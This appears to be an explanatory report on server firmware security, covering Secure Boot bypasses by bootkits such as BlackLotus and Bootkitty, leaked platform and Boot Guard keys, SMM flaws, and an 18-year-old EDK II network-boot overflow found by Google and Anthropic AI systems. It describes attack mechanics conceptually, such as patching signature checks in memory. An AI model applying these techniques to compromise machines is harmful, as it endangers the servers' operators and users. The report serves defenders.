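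Some manufacturers build a shell into the firmware and hide it when Secure Boot is on. According to CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026), an attacker with administrator rights can get round this by creating several boot entries for the shell. Gigabyte traced its case to firmware from AMI, a large supplier, that didn't remove all of the entries. Cisco's UCS servers have a variation of the flaw. A dbx update probably won't help, since firmware generally doesn't check the signatures of its own built-in parts. Operators need new firmware from the manufacturer.

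#### PKfail

PKfail concerns the platform key, which is at the top of Secure Boot's chain of trust. AMI supplied manufacturers with a test key whose certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". It expected them to replace the key, but many didn't. Someone then published the private half of the key on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password.

Binarly, which disclosed the problem in 2024, found untrusted test keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it scanned. The list of affected devices had almost 900 entries, and the firmware dated from 2012 to 2024. Anyone with the leaked key can add their own certificate to db or delete entries from dbx on a machine that uses that key, so revoking individual programs won't stop them.

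Users uploaded 10,095 firmware images to a free checking service, and 791 of them, including some from servers, contained an untrusted key (*PKfail*, 2024). The problem has since shrunk, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among that year's releases (*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, 2025). Older machines stay vulnerable until someone replaces the key.

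### BlackLotus, Bootkitty and HybridPetya

Researchers have shown UEFI bootkits since 2012, but few have turned up in real attacks.

| Bootkit | First described | Target | Way past Secure Boot | Seen in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPecter and FinSpy | 2021 | Windows | None | Yes |
| BlackLotus | 2023 | Windows | Old Windows boot programs, then its own MOK | Yes, in small numbers |
| Bootkitty | 2024 | A few versions of Ubuntu Linux | None in the first sample, firmware flaws in another version | No |
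| HybridPetya | 2025 | Windows | A signed recovery tool, in one version | No |

BlackLotus was the first known bootkit to defeat Secure Boot on up-to-date machines. Its seller had offered it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. ESET (2023) found a BlackLotus component through telemetry from ESET products in late 2022 and confirmed that the advertised bootkit was real. It found only a few samples and could not work out how they reached victims.

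BlackLotus exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. More than a year later, the vulnerable boot programs still weren't in dbx, so BlackLotus could bring its own copies. Its installer, running with administrator rights, turned off disk encryption and other protections, put the old boot programs in place and restarted the machine. The flaw then let BlackLotus run code early enough to add its own MOK, after which it no longer needed the flaw. Each time the Windows machine started, a genuine Microsoft-signed shim, built for Linux, checked the bootkit against the attacker's key and ran it.

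#### What a bootkit does to a Linux kernel

Bootkitty is the first known UEFI bootkit for Linux. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing site, in November 2024. ESET believes it is a prototype and saw no sign of anyone using it in attacks.

The shim starts Bootkitty in place of GRUB. If Secure Boot is on, Bootkitty changes two firmware functions so that every file passes verification. It then loads the real GRUB and alters it in memory so that GRUB skips its signature checks. After the kernel unpacks itself but before it starts, Bootkitty changes the function that checks module signatures so that it always reports success. It also changes a setting so that the first program the kernel runs loads the attacker's library.

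The kernel then starts normally but no longer checks module signatures, so a rootkit module like VoidLink's would load even if the operator had configured the kernel to require them. An operator who compared the kernel file on disk with the original would find no difference, because Bootkitty changes only the copy in memory. However, a check of the boot partition would find the replaced GRUB.

Bootkitty is crude. It writes its changes to fixed places in the kernel without checking the version, so it may crash a machine running the wrong one. It also leaves obvious traces, such as an altered kernel version name. ESET suggests testing for it by trying to load a harmless unsigned kernel module, which a machine with Secure Boot on should refuse unless Bootkitty is present.

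The sample that ESET analysed was signed only by its author, so it couldn't start under Secure Boot unless the attacker had already added a key. Another version avoided this restriction by exploiting LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in firmware code that runs before Secure Boot's checks.

HybridPetya is ransomware that resembles NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion of damage in 2017. It encrypts the index of files on a Windows disk while showing a fake disk check. One version gets past Secure Boot with CVE-2024-7344, a flaw in recovery tools from seven companies. ESET (2025) had disclosed the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had already revoked the tools. HybridPetya's author probably worked out the details missing from the disclosure by studying the vulnerable program. ESET had seen no real infections when it described the malware in September 2025, and thinks HybridPetya may be another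 prototype.

The public evidence of bootkits in real attacks comes from Windows. Bootkitty shows that the method works on Linux, and attackers have had time to improve on it. Bootkits are also hard to detect from within the operating system, so the lack of reported cases on Linux servers is only weak evidence that there are none.

### Why revocation is slow

One constraint is space, since many machines have only about 32 kilobytes for dbx. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB that affected many distributions and versions. The shim project's *SBAT.md* reports that blocking it took 150 hashes and three certificates, or about 10 kilobytes. Some older machines didn't have room. BlackLotus caused the same problem because so many old Windows boot programs had the flaw it exploited. The 11 shims needed only about half a kilobyte, because each hash takes up 48 bytes in dbx.

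Revoking Microsoft's third-party certificate would save space, but it would also block every Linux shim signed under it and the option ROMs on many network and graphics cards.

Revocation can also stop a server from booting if it still uses a bootloader that the update adds to dbx. Old installation discs and recovery drives that use a revoked bootloader won't boot either. CERT/CC advises operators to update boot programs and db first and dbx afterwards, and to test before a wide rollout. A mistake could be very expensive on a cluster of thousands of servers, so some operators will put the update off.

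Revocation can take months. ESET reported the 11 shims in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them almost four months later, after one postponement. Revoking the recovery tools took about seven months. BlackLotus's boot programs had already gone more than 13 months without revocation when ESET published its analysis.

The list then has to reach each machine. Windows normally installs dbx updates automatically. Linux machines usually get them through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service or a firmware update from the manufacturer, and operators who have turned off automatic updates have to arrange this themselves. Virtual machines with Secure Boot have their own copies of the lists, which also need updating. Matrosov and Pagani found that the UEFI Forum's official copy of dbx lacked some hashes that were in Microsoft's, which left anyone who relied on the Forum's copy open to a known bypass for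 more than six months.

### The 2011 certificates expire

Microsoft's main Secure Boot certificates from 2011 expired in 2026, two in June and the last on 19 October. Machines without the 2023 replacements still start normally, as Hicks (2025) confirmed in a November 2026 update to *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*.

Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, so the expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates does not block old shims. As long as a 2011 certificate stays in db and out of dbx, the firmware accepts everything Microsoft signed with it, except programs that dbx lists individually.

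Expiry does affect updates. One of the expired certificates is the KEK that approves Microsoft's changes to db and dbx. A machine without its replacement can't receive new revocations, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). So a neglected machine keeps trusting old programs even if Microsoft later revokes them. It also won't run a new Linux shim that has only a 2023 signature. Some administrators may be tempted to solve that by turning Secure Boot off, which Microsoft advises against.

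Only the holder of the platform key, normally the manufacturer, can approve a new KEK. Some machines therefore need a firmware update, which the manufacturer may not provide once support has ended. Older GPU servers that operators keep running for less demanding work could be left without the update.

The new certificates improve on the old ones by splitting the third-party certificate in two, one for bootloaders and one for option ROMs (Microsoft, 2025). An operator can now trust the start-up code on a network card without also trusting every third-party bootloader.

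### Revoking by version

After BootHole, the shim's developers worked with Microsoft on Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes versions instead of single files. Each boot program contains a name and a generation number, both protected by the program's signature. Developers raise the number when they fix a serious flaw. The machine stores the minimum number allowed for each name, and the shim won't load a program with a lower one.

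Suppose GRUB is at generation 3 when someone finds a flaw. Every distribution releases a fixed GRUB marked 4, and the minimum on each machine rises to 4. That change blocks every distribution's older SBAT-marked copies of GRUB without making the list longer. If one distribution makes a mistake in its own fix, it can raise a separate number that affects only its own product. Microsoft introduced a similar system for Windows boot programs in 2024.

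SBAT would make another vulnerability like BootHole much easier to handle, but the shim enforces it, and shims before version 15.3 don't support it. An attacker can therefore use an old shim to load a GRUB that SBAT has revoked. Blocking the old shims still requires adding their hashes to dbx one at a time. SBAT updates can also cause failures. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, mentions updates that year that stopped some dual-boot computers from starting.

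Kernels are another gap, because a kernel without SBAT data can be blocked only by revoking the key that signed it. Revoking the key also blocks good kernels signed with it. An attacker might therefore boot an old, properly signed kernel with a known bug, then use the bug to load a rootkit.

### An operator's own keys

An operator can also replace the manufacturer's keys with its own and trust only the boot programs it has signed. The 11 shims, the DT Research tools and the old Windows programs that BlackLotus uses would then fail the check, even if no one had revoked them. Matrosov and Pagani recommend custom certificates for this reason.

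This is a lot of work for a company with many kinds of laptop, but it is more practical for a GPU cluster, where thousands of identical servers need only one bootloader and a few kernels. However, a network card may not work during start-up if the firmware no longer trusts its option ROM, so the operator has to add Microsoft's new option ROM certificate or the hash of each ROM.

The operator also has to revoke its own old bootloaders and kernels, a job Microsoft otherwise handles. It has to guard its private keys, because anyone who stole them could sign a bootkit that the whole fleet would accept. NSA suggests that particularly sensitive machines could each have a different platform key, though the operator would then have to sign every KEK change separately for each machine.

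Custom keys don't protect against flaws in the firmware itself. On an affected server, an attacker could still open the built-in UEFI shell until the operator installed the manufacturer's fix.

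## Can a server be attacked while it boots from the network?

Secure Boot checks the programs that the firmware loads, but it doesn't protect the firmware from bugs in its own code. A server that boots from the network is especially exposed to such bugs, because its firmware processes messages from other machines every time it starts. In October 2026, the TianoCore project disclosed a serious bug of this kind in EDK II, the open-source code from which most manufacturers build their UEFI firmware. An attacker on the network can use it to take over a server before the operating system loads. Google's researchers have done this in a laboratory, but nobody has reported a real attack.

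### How network boot works

In network boot, also known as PXE (Preboot Execution Environment), the firmware gets its first program from another machine instead of a local disk. Quarkslab, a French security company, describes the process in EDK II, which goes roughly like this:

1. The firmware starts its network software and asks the network for an address.
2. A DHCP server, which hands out addresses, replies with one and tells the firmware where to find a boot server.
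3. If the reply gives the boot server's name rather than its address, the firmware looks the address up.
4. The firmware downloads a small boot program, usually over TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files.
5. If Secure Boot is on, the firmware checks the boot program's signature.
6. The firmware runs the boot program, which fetches the operating system or an installer.

Large clusters use network boot because hundreds or thousands of machines may need the same operating system and settings, and it is easier to keep one copy on a central server, as Security Boulevard's *PixieFail Bugs in UEFI Open Source Implementation Threaten Computers* (2024) explains. Administrators can also set up a new server remotely while its disk is still empty. An AI server in such a cluster may boot from the network at every restart.

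To boot from the network, the firmware needs a full set of network software, which runs in the DXE phase with complete control of the machine. No firewall, security agent or kernel protection is running yet. The firmware also often lacks basic protections of its own, such as the stack canaries that Matrosov and Pagani found missing.

An attacker on the boot network can interfere even without a bug. TFTP has no passwords or encryption, so the attacker could pose as the boot server and send their own program. Secure Boot should reject that program at step 5. A flaw in the network software is more serious because the attacker can use it before the firmware reaches that check.

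### A 504-byte buffer

The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in EDK II's network-boot driver. While running, the driver listens for ICMP error messages, which machines send to report network problems such as an unreachable address. It copies each message into a field that holds 504 bytes.

The driver makes two mistakes, according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), which reports on TianoCore's advisory. It keeps copying after the field is full. Also, when a message is stored in several pieces, it moves forward by the total length so far instead of the length of the latest piece, so later pieces land too far along. No earlier code limits the message's length. Both the IPv4 and IPv6 versions are affected, and TianoCore rates the severity 9.5 out of 10.

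An attacker without a password can crash the machine and stop it from booting by sending an oversized message at the right time. On a cluster where every server boots over the network, this could keep many servers offline. An attacker who also knows the target's firmware build can overwrite the driver's data so that the processor runs their code.

Secure Boot doesn't stop this attack because it checks programs when the firmware loads them, and the attacker's code arrives as data. The vulnerable driver that receives the data is a genuine part of the firmware and is already running. By the time the firmware checks the boot program's signature, the attacker may control the code that does the checking.

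Google's researchers demonstrated this with attack code that repaired the memory damaged by the overflow, so that the machine wouldn't crash, and then altered the firmware's signature checks. The machine booted an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

Measured boot has a similar weakness. It records a hash of each component before the component runs, usually in a security chip called a TPM, so that someone can check later what the machine loaded. The recorded hash of the firmware would still be correct, because the attack changes only the copy in memory. An attacker in control of the firmware could then record the hash of the expected boot program and run a different one. TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server* reports that HD Moore, creator of the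 security testing tool Metasploit, also sees a possible risk to disk encryption.

### What limits the attack

The attack works only if the target is booting from the network when the message arrives, so machines that start only from their own disks aren't exposed. The flaw doesn't help an outsider get into the network. The attacker doesn't have to be on the server's local network, because the message can cross from one network to another. In practice, they still need a foothold inside the organisation, as ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* points out, because a well-run boot network isn't reachable from the internet.

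To run code, an attacker needs an exploit that fits the exact firmware build. This is an obstacle in an office with many kinds of computer, but less of one in a GPU cluster of identical servers. The attacker could buy or rent one server of the same model and develop the exploit on it. On a bare-metal cloud, the rented server might come from the target's own fleet.

The attacker's code also doesn't survive a restart. The warning in TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk won't help is true only if the attacker installs something lasting in the firmware before the restart. An attacker who stays on the boot network may not need to do this, because they can repeat the attack the next time the server starts.

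It isn't clear how many servers have the flaw. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, the main independent suppliers of UEFI firmware, all use EDK II extensively, and Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II, includes the vulnerable driver. Intel knows of no affected products among those it still supports. It leaves the driver out of its own reference code but says that makers of motherboards and computers may add it, so a server with an Intel processor may still be vulnerable.

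### Two AI systems found the same bug

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees the results, the system cross-checks possible bugs, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model independently found the same flaw. It worked from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, tests, patches for older versions and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked all of these before the fix went to EDK II's maintainers. TianoCore credits Alex Matrosov, now at Anthropic, and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google. Both companies sell AI models and have an interest in publicising such discoveries, but the bug is real and TianoCore has fixed it.

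The flaw is 18 years old. The faulty length calculation dates from April 2008, and developers copied it into the IPv6 code in November 2010. The first news stories gave the flaw's age as 16 years, which is the age of the IPv6 copy, and later ones gave it as 18.

*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's account, that maintainers revised the code four times without noticing the bug. Security auditors and automated testing projects also missed it.

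In January 2024, Quarkslab disclosed PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in the same package of network code, NetworkPkg. One was a buffer overflow that a hostile DHCP server could trigger with an overlong identifier. Another let an attacker read memory beyond the end of a message. AMI, Insyde, Phoenix, Microsoft and Arm used the vulnerable code. GCVE's *Out-of-Bounds Read in EDK II Network Package* (2024), the public record for the memory-reading flaw, lists no known exploitation.

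Quarkslab found all nine during what it called a "cursory inspection", according to SecurityWeek. That suggests the package was in poor condition and that a careful human review might have found the 2008 bug too. But NetworkPkg has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package. AI review probably helped here mainly because nobody else was examining the code.

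### A patch that came out early

Matrosov and Holmes-Mitra had planned to disclose the flaw in January 2027, which would have given manufacturers time to prepare updates. But in September, AMI posted a proposed fix on GitHub, where anyone could see which lines were at fault, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. TianoCore merged a fix on 15 October and published its advisory a week later.

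Details of other vulnerabilities leaked at around the same time. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, describes a PHP flaw that became public a day early and a batch of Linux kernel bugs that someone sent to a public mailing list instead of a private one. In November, details of a serious Java flaw also leaked, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026). Firmware makers can't respond nearly as fast, so an early leak of a firmware flaw does more harm.

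### From EDK II to the server

A fix in EDK II has to pass through several organisations, each with its own product and schedule, before it protects any server.

| Who | What they have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TianoCore | Correct the shared source code | Done on 15 October |
| AMI, Insyde, Phoenix and others | Add the fix to their own versions of the firmware | Varies by supplier |
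| Server makers | Build, test and publish an update for each model | HPE and Supermicro have updates for several models, others vary |
| Operators | Install the update and restart each server | No public count |

HPE's fixed versions are dated 11 to 13 November, about four weeks after TianoCore's fix, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). IlSoftware.it reports updates from Supermicro. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

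CERT/CC told Gigabyte about the built-in UEFI shell flaw on 8 April 2026, and Gigabyte confirmed it in a statement dated 8 July. The fix requires no changes to keys or certificates, so the new flaw avoids Secure Boot's revocation problem.

Operators then add their own delays, because a firmware update usually means taking a server out of service, sometimes for an hour or more. The August 2026 firmware for the DGX B300 came out before AMI's public patch, so operators who still run it should ask NVIDIA whether the flaw affects them.

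Until an update arrives, the simplest protection is to turn network boot off. This is easy on a server that uses it only for installation. A cluster that loads its operating system over the network at every start would have to switch to local disks or rely on keeping attackers off the boot network.

Nobody had reported attacks by 2 December, but ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) mentions exploit code in three public GitHub repositories. Crashing a machine is much easier than running code on it, so the public exploits may only cause crashes. A capable attacker could still use the patch to work out how to run code.

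### Does AI discovery help defenders?

AI has made firmware bugs much cheaper to find. The security company Forescout used Claude models to examine ten network stacks found in industrial, medical and other devices. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that Forescout confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new, for at most about $2,300 in model costs. The work took 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of checking, while an earlier project took about nine months of manual analysis. Those figures exclude the time Forescout spent building the system. The system also missed 49 of the 82 known vulnerabilities used for comparison.

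Newer models are better at finding bugs. In a test by Anthropic on 21 old bugs in ordinary software, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the newer models recognised several of the bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The project also found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, that could let it run unverified firmware.

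Many AI findings turn out to be wrong or hard to prove, and maintainers who are already busy have to sort through them. Finite State, which sells firmware security products, flagged 802 possible code-injection flaws in device firmware and demonstrated only 68. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that the PostgreSQL database project recently delayed a release by three weeks to fit in extra bug fixes. NetworkPkg had no designated maintainer to sort through such findings.

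Two companies found this bug within about four months of each other, so an attacker with a similar model could have found it too and told nobody. EDK II's source code is public, which makes the search easier for everyone. It is therefore getting riskier to leave old bugs alone or keep them secret for long, even when nobody leaks the patch.

For the next few months, many operators are probably in more danger than before the disclosure, because attackers now know where the bug is and most of the updates haven't reached operators yet. Over several years they should be safer, since new servers will ship without the bug. The length of the dangerous period depends mostly on the companies that adapt EDK II patches for servers. AI can help them adapt and test the patches, but they still have to try the firmware on real hardware, and operators have to restart machines.

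A manufacturer that controls more of its own firmware can fix flaws faster. Oxide, which designs its servers' hardware and software together, is using Claude Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in its own code, from the firmware up. Owners of older servers are in the worst position, because if the manufacturer has stopped releasing firmware for a model, that model's network-boot code will keep a flaw that anyone can now look up.

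## How can malware survive in motherboard firmware?

An attacker who takes over a server through the network-boot flaw loses control at the next restart unless they leave malware behind. The obvious place for it is the SPI flash chip, because the processor runs the code there before anything on a disk. The attacker has to write to the chip, and the changed firmware has to pass whatever checks the machine makes when it starts. Some attacks avoid both problems by changing data the firmware reads instead of the firmware's code.

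### Write protection

Manufacturers can't make the chip read-only, because the firmware keeps its settings there and sometimes needs updates. In the intended design, described in IOActive's *Back to the Future with Platform Security* (2023), firmware code changes only during start-up, through signed updates. Settings can change while the operating system is running, but only through System Management Mode (SMM).

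Eclypsium's *Protecting System Firmware Storage* explains how Intel chipsets protect firmware from being overwritten. In the oldest protection, when software turns on writing, the chipset forces the processor into System Management Mode (SMM), where the firmware either allows the change or turns writing off again. This leaves a very short gap when writing is on, and an attacker who keeps sending write commands from another thread will eventually get one through. Researchers named this race condition Speed Racer, and the LoJax implant later used it in real attacks.

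A newer setting closes the gap by making the chip writable only while the processor is in SMM. The firmware can also mark up to five ranges of the chip as protected and lock them until the next restart. Even code running in SMM can't write to locked ranges, though the manufacturer has to leave the settings area writable. AMD has similar protections, and its newer ROM Armor lets SMM change only listed parts of the chip.

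The firmware has to set these locks again every time the machine starts. TianoCore's *Register Lock* tells manufacturers to do so in every kind of start-up, including waking from sleep, updating and recovery. Many manufacturers don't do this correctly. IOActive found various AMD machines on which an attacker with high privileges could write to the flash directly from the operating system.

The firmware checks the manufacturer's signature before it installs an update, but an attacker who can write to the chip directly bypasses that check. An attacker with a leaked signing key can also sign a malicious update that passes it. In 2023 a ransomware group broke into MSI, which makes motherboards and laptops, and published 27 firmware-signing keys that affected 57 products, according to Matrosov and Pagani.

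### Hardware checks of the first block

Intel Boot Guard and AMD Platform Secure Boot are meant to stop a machine from running altered firmware, however it got onto the chip. Both start from something an attacker can't rewrite. *Intel® Boot Guard* sets out Intel's version:

1. The processor's microcode checks a small program signed by Intel.
2. That program checks a file of the manufacturer's keys against a hash in the chipset's fuses, which the manufacturer can set only once.
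3. It uses those keys to check a second file, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware.
4. It runs the first block only if the hash matches.

Intel's program checks only the first block because checking the whole image would take too long. The first block then has to check the rest, using code that the manufacturer supplies. Boot Guard doesn't cover the firmware's settings at all.

A manufacturer can also configure Boot Guard badly, for example by setting the machine to keep booting after a failed check. Binarly (2021) describes a bypass on Gigabyte hardware that relied partly on a weak configuration.

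#### AMD Platform Secure Boot

On AMD machines, the security processor checks the SEC and PEI phases before it releases the main cores. PEI then checks the DXE phase with a method that each manufacturer designs. In *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), the security company IOActive reported that almost none of its test machines had this feature switched on. Acer replied that the feature was optional. Lenovo had made it standard on consumer laptops in 2022 and didn't want to risk enabling it on older ones. Huawei planned no change and asked IOActive not to publish.

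One of the few machines that did use the feature was a Lenovo ThinkPad. Its firmware kept a list of hashes for the DXE phase, but the list left out one section of code, and nothing protected the list itself. IOActive replaced a driver in that section with a malicious one, and the machine ran it. Lenovo has since released updates.

If a manufacturer leaves the fuses unset, an attacker can set them to disable the feature permanently. The machines IOActive names are laptops, and server makers may do better. AMD told ServeTheHome that a manufacturer can use the fuses to bind a processor to its own firmware-signing key. An operator still needs to check the fuses or ask the supplier whether the manufacturer did this. An attacker with physical access may also be able to bypass the check. AMD acknowledged in August 2025 that disturbing the voltage of one desktop chip could do so, but it considers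 such attacks outside its threat model (Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025)).

#### Leaked keys

Boot Guard also fails if someone publishes the manufacturer's private keys, which has happened at least three times, according to Matrosov and Pagani.

| Year | Source of the leak | Boot Guard keys | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Intel, Insyde and Lenovo firmware files on GitHub | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, including those affected by a sixth key for another component |
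| 2023 | The MSI break-in | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| 2025 | A firmware update package from Clevo, a laptop maker | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

An attacker with the right key can sign a malicious first block that the hardware will accept as genuine. The manufacturer can't fix this with an update, because the fuses on machines it has already sold still contain the old hash. The attacker still needs a way to write to the flash, according to CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025).

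### System Management Mode

The processor enters SMM when it receives a special interrupt. It pauses the kernel and any hypervisor, runs one of the firmware's handlers and then resumes the paused software. The handlers do jobs such as saving firmware settings, which is why SMM can write to the flash on many machines.

The kernel can't read SMM's memory, so a security tool running in the kernel can't check whether the SMM handlers are the ones the manufacturer installed. When IOActive tried to read this memory on a test laptop, it got only a meaningless repeated value.

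An attacker with administrator privileges can't normally add code to SMM, but a flawed handler may let them do so. The kernel sends a handler a request by leaving data, or the address of data, where the handler will look for it. The handler should check that the address is outside SMM's own memory. If it doesn't, an attacker can supply an address inside, and the handler will overwrite protected memory. Other flawed handlers run a function at an address that the attacker chose.

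#### The Gigabyte flaws

In July 2025, CERT/CC's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025) described four flaws of this kind that Binarly had found in Gigabyte's firmware. Three let an attacker write to SMM's memory. The fourth let the attacker control the functions that read, write and erase the flash chip. An attacker with administrator rights could trigger the flaws from the running operating system, in some cases remotely.

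AMI, which supplied the original code, had already fixed the flaws and told its customers confidentially, but the vulnerable code was still in Gigabyte's firmware. More than a hundred product lines were potentially affected, all on older Intel platforms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical UEFI vulnerabilities found in Gigabyte motherboards*. Gigabyte released updates, but not for four models it no longer supports. Nobody had reported attacks at the time. Vulners' *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* lists exploit code from August 2026 for one of the flaws, so unpatched boards are now easier targets.

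CERT/CC says attackers could also use these flaws to disable Boot Guard. That claim is probably too strong for a correctly configured machine. According to Dasharo's *Firmware Update Dependencies*, the fuses exist to stop anyone from disabling Boot Guard by rewriting the flash. An attacker in SMM could still change parts of the flash chip that neither Boot Guard nor the manufacturer's own code checks.

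Those were mostly desktop boards, but servers have similar flaws. In April 2026, AMD reported a flaw in an SMM driver that handles its processors' configuration data. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists EPYC server processors from the 7002 to the 9005 series as affected, along with the MI300A, a data-centre chip that combines a processor and a GPU. An attacker needs kernel-level access to exploit the flaw, and AMD has fixed versions for each affected product.

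#### Sinkclose

Sinkclose, which IOActive's researchers found and AMD disclosed in August 2024, was a flaw in AMD's processors rather than in one manufacturer's handler. Firmware is supposed to lock SMM's configuration during start-up so that the kernel can't change it. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7014* (2024) explains that the lock left out two settings that affect where the processor looks for SMM's data. An attacker with kernel access could change them and then trigger an SMM interrupt, causing even a correctly written handler to use the wrong data.

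The flaw affects AMD processors going back to 2006, according to TechSpot. AMD's *SMM Lock Bypass* lists fixes for the first four generations of EPYC and for the MI300A. AMD initially left out the Ryzen 3000 desktop chips but added them within two weeks, after criticism. By November 2024, AMD had a fix for every product on its list, although the list doesn't include many older chips.

Operators of EPYC servers could fix Sinkclose with either new firmware or a microcode update, which doesn't require rewriting the flash. The microcode is much easier to install across a cluster, but the operating system has to load it again at every start. An attacker who controls the boot process could prevent it from loading, so the firmware update is the better long-term fix. A US government assessment recorded no exploitation of Sinkclose as of September 2024 (CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31315 (GCVE-0-2023-31315)*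 (2024)).

AMD and Intel have both tried to make SMM less powerful. AMD's SMM Supervisor limits which memory and hardware settings a handler can reach. Intel's BIOS Guard removes SMM handlers from the process that updates the flash, so a flaw in a handler shouldn't be enough to replace the firmware. Both protections depend on the manufacturer to adopt them and configure them properly.

### Malicious logos and settings

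Many manufacturers let the owner replace the logo shown during start-up. The firmware often reads the custom image from the disk's boot partition, where anyone with administrator rights can put a file. The LogoFAIL flaws, which one version of Bootkitty exploited, are in the code that reads these images. An attacker saves a malformed image there and restarts the machine. The firmware overflows its memory when it reads the image, then runs the attacker's code in the DXE phase.

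Boot Guard and AMD's equivalent don't stop a malicious boot logo, because the firmware reads the image after the hardware has finished its checks (Binarly, 2023). The attack doesn't change any firmware code, so all the hashes match. Machines that read the logo only from a signed part of the firmware are much safer. Matrosov and Pagani report that automated tests with random input crashed the image-reading code within seconds.

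Attackers can get in through firmware settings in a similar way. CVE-2024-0762, the Phoenix flaw, was in firmware for Intel Core desktop and laptop processors. The code that handled settings for the TPM, the security chip used in measured boot, could overflow its memory when it read one of those settings. An attacker needed local access to the machine to exploit this. Eclypsium's *UEFIcanhazbufferoverflow* notes that a TPM does not protect against the flaw, because the fault is in the UEFI code. Phoenix Technologies had fixes ready in April 2024.

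Firmware programmers often make this kind of mistake when they read a setting in two steps. The program first requests the setting, providing a space in memory and giving its size. If the setting is too long, the request fails and replaces the size with the setting's real length. If the program then repeats the request with the new size but the same space, the data runs past the end of that space.

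Tereshkin, Matrosov and Zabrocki, in *Safeguarding UEFI Ecosystem*, found this mistake in Intel's reference code for servers. They also found a worse flaw in the same code, a factory-testing feature that ran unsigned programs loaded from the settings. The feature was supposed to work only with someone physically at the machine, but Intel's placeholder for that check always returned true, and some firmware suppliers never replaced it. Dell had permanently disabled the feature, though the researchers found two other overflows in settings on its PowerEdge servers. Intel later changed the placeholder to return false.

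An attacker can hide a payload in the firmware settings without altering any firmware driver, and many security tools inspect only the drivers. The payloads in these cases also did not show up in the measured-boot records.

### From the flash chip to the kernel

Suppose an attacker has replaced one DXE driver in the flash. The machine then starts roughly like this:

1. The hardware checks the first block, which the attacker hasn't touched, and finds nothing wrong.
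2. The firmware loads the altered driver along with the others, because the manufacturer's own check is missing or incomplete.
3. The driver waits until UEFI has loaded the bootloader and approved its signature, then changes the bootloader in memory.
4. The bootloader loads the kernel, and the attacker's code changes the kernel before it starts, much as Bootkitty does.
5. The kernel runs with the attacker's rootkit inside it. The driver may also have installed an SMM handler, which can interfere with the kernel later.

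The disk can be perfectly clean throughout. Reinstalling the operating system just gives the implant a new kernel to alter at the next start.

| What the operator does | Altered firmware code | Payload in a firmware setting | Malicious logo on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstalls but keeps the boot partition | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Wipes or replaces every disk | Survives | Survives | Gone |
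| Starts a clean image from the network | Survives | Survives | Survives if the disk stays in the machine |
| Installs an ordinary firmware update | Usually gone, unless the implant interferes | Often survives, because updates tend to keep settings | Survives, but the update may fix the flaw it needs |

Firmware updates are not a reliable way of removing malware, because the compromised firmware may control their installation. IOActive warns that a well-made implant can resist ordinary updates.

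### What makes an implant expensive

An implant has to match the machine's firmware, because two boards with the same processor can have different drivers, flash layouts and protections, and a firmware update can change any of them. PT SWARM's *Slowburn*, a detailed study of the configuration data that AMD processors read from the flash, covers one laptop motherboard with one firmware version. An attacker who wanted to reach ten server models would have to repeat much of this analysis for each model.

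Mistakes can also expose the attack. *Slowburn* finds that an invalid value in AMD's configuration data will probably stop the machine from booting, although the security processor then tries a backup copy. Changing only part of the firmware is risky too, because an old first block may not work with newer code, according to flashrom's *Firmware updates vs SPI write-protection*. A technician is likely to examine a server that suddenly won't start.

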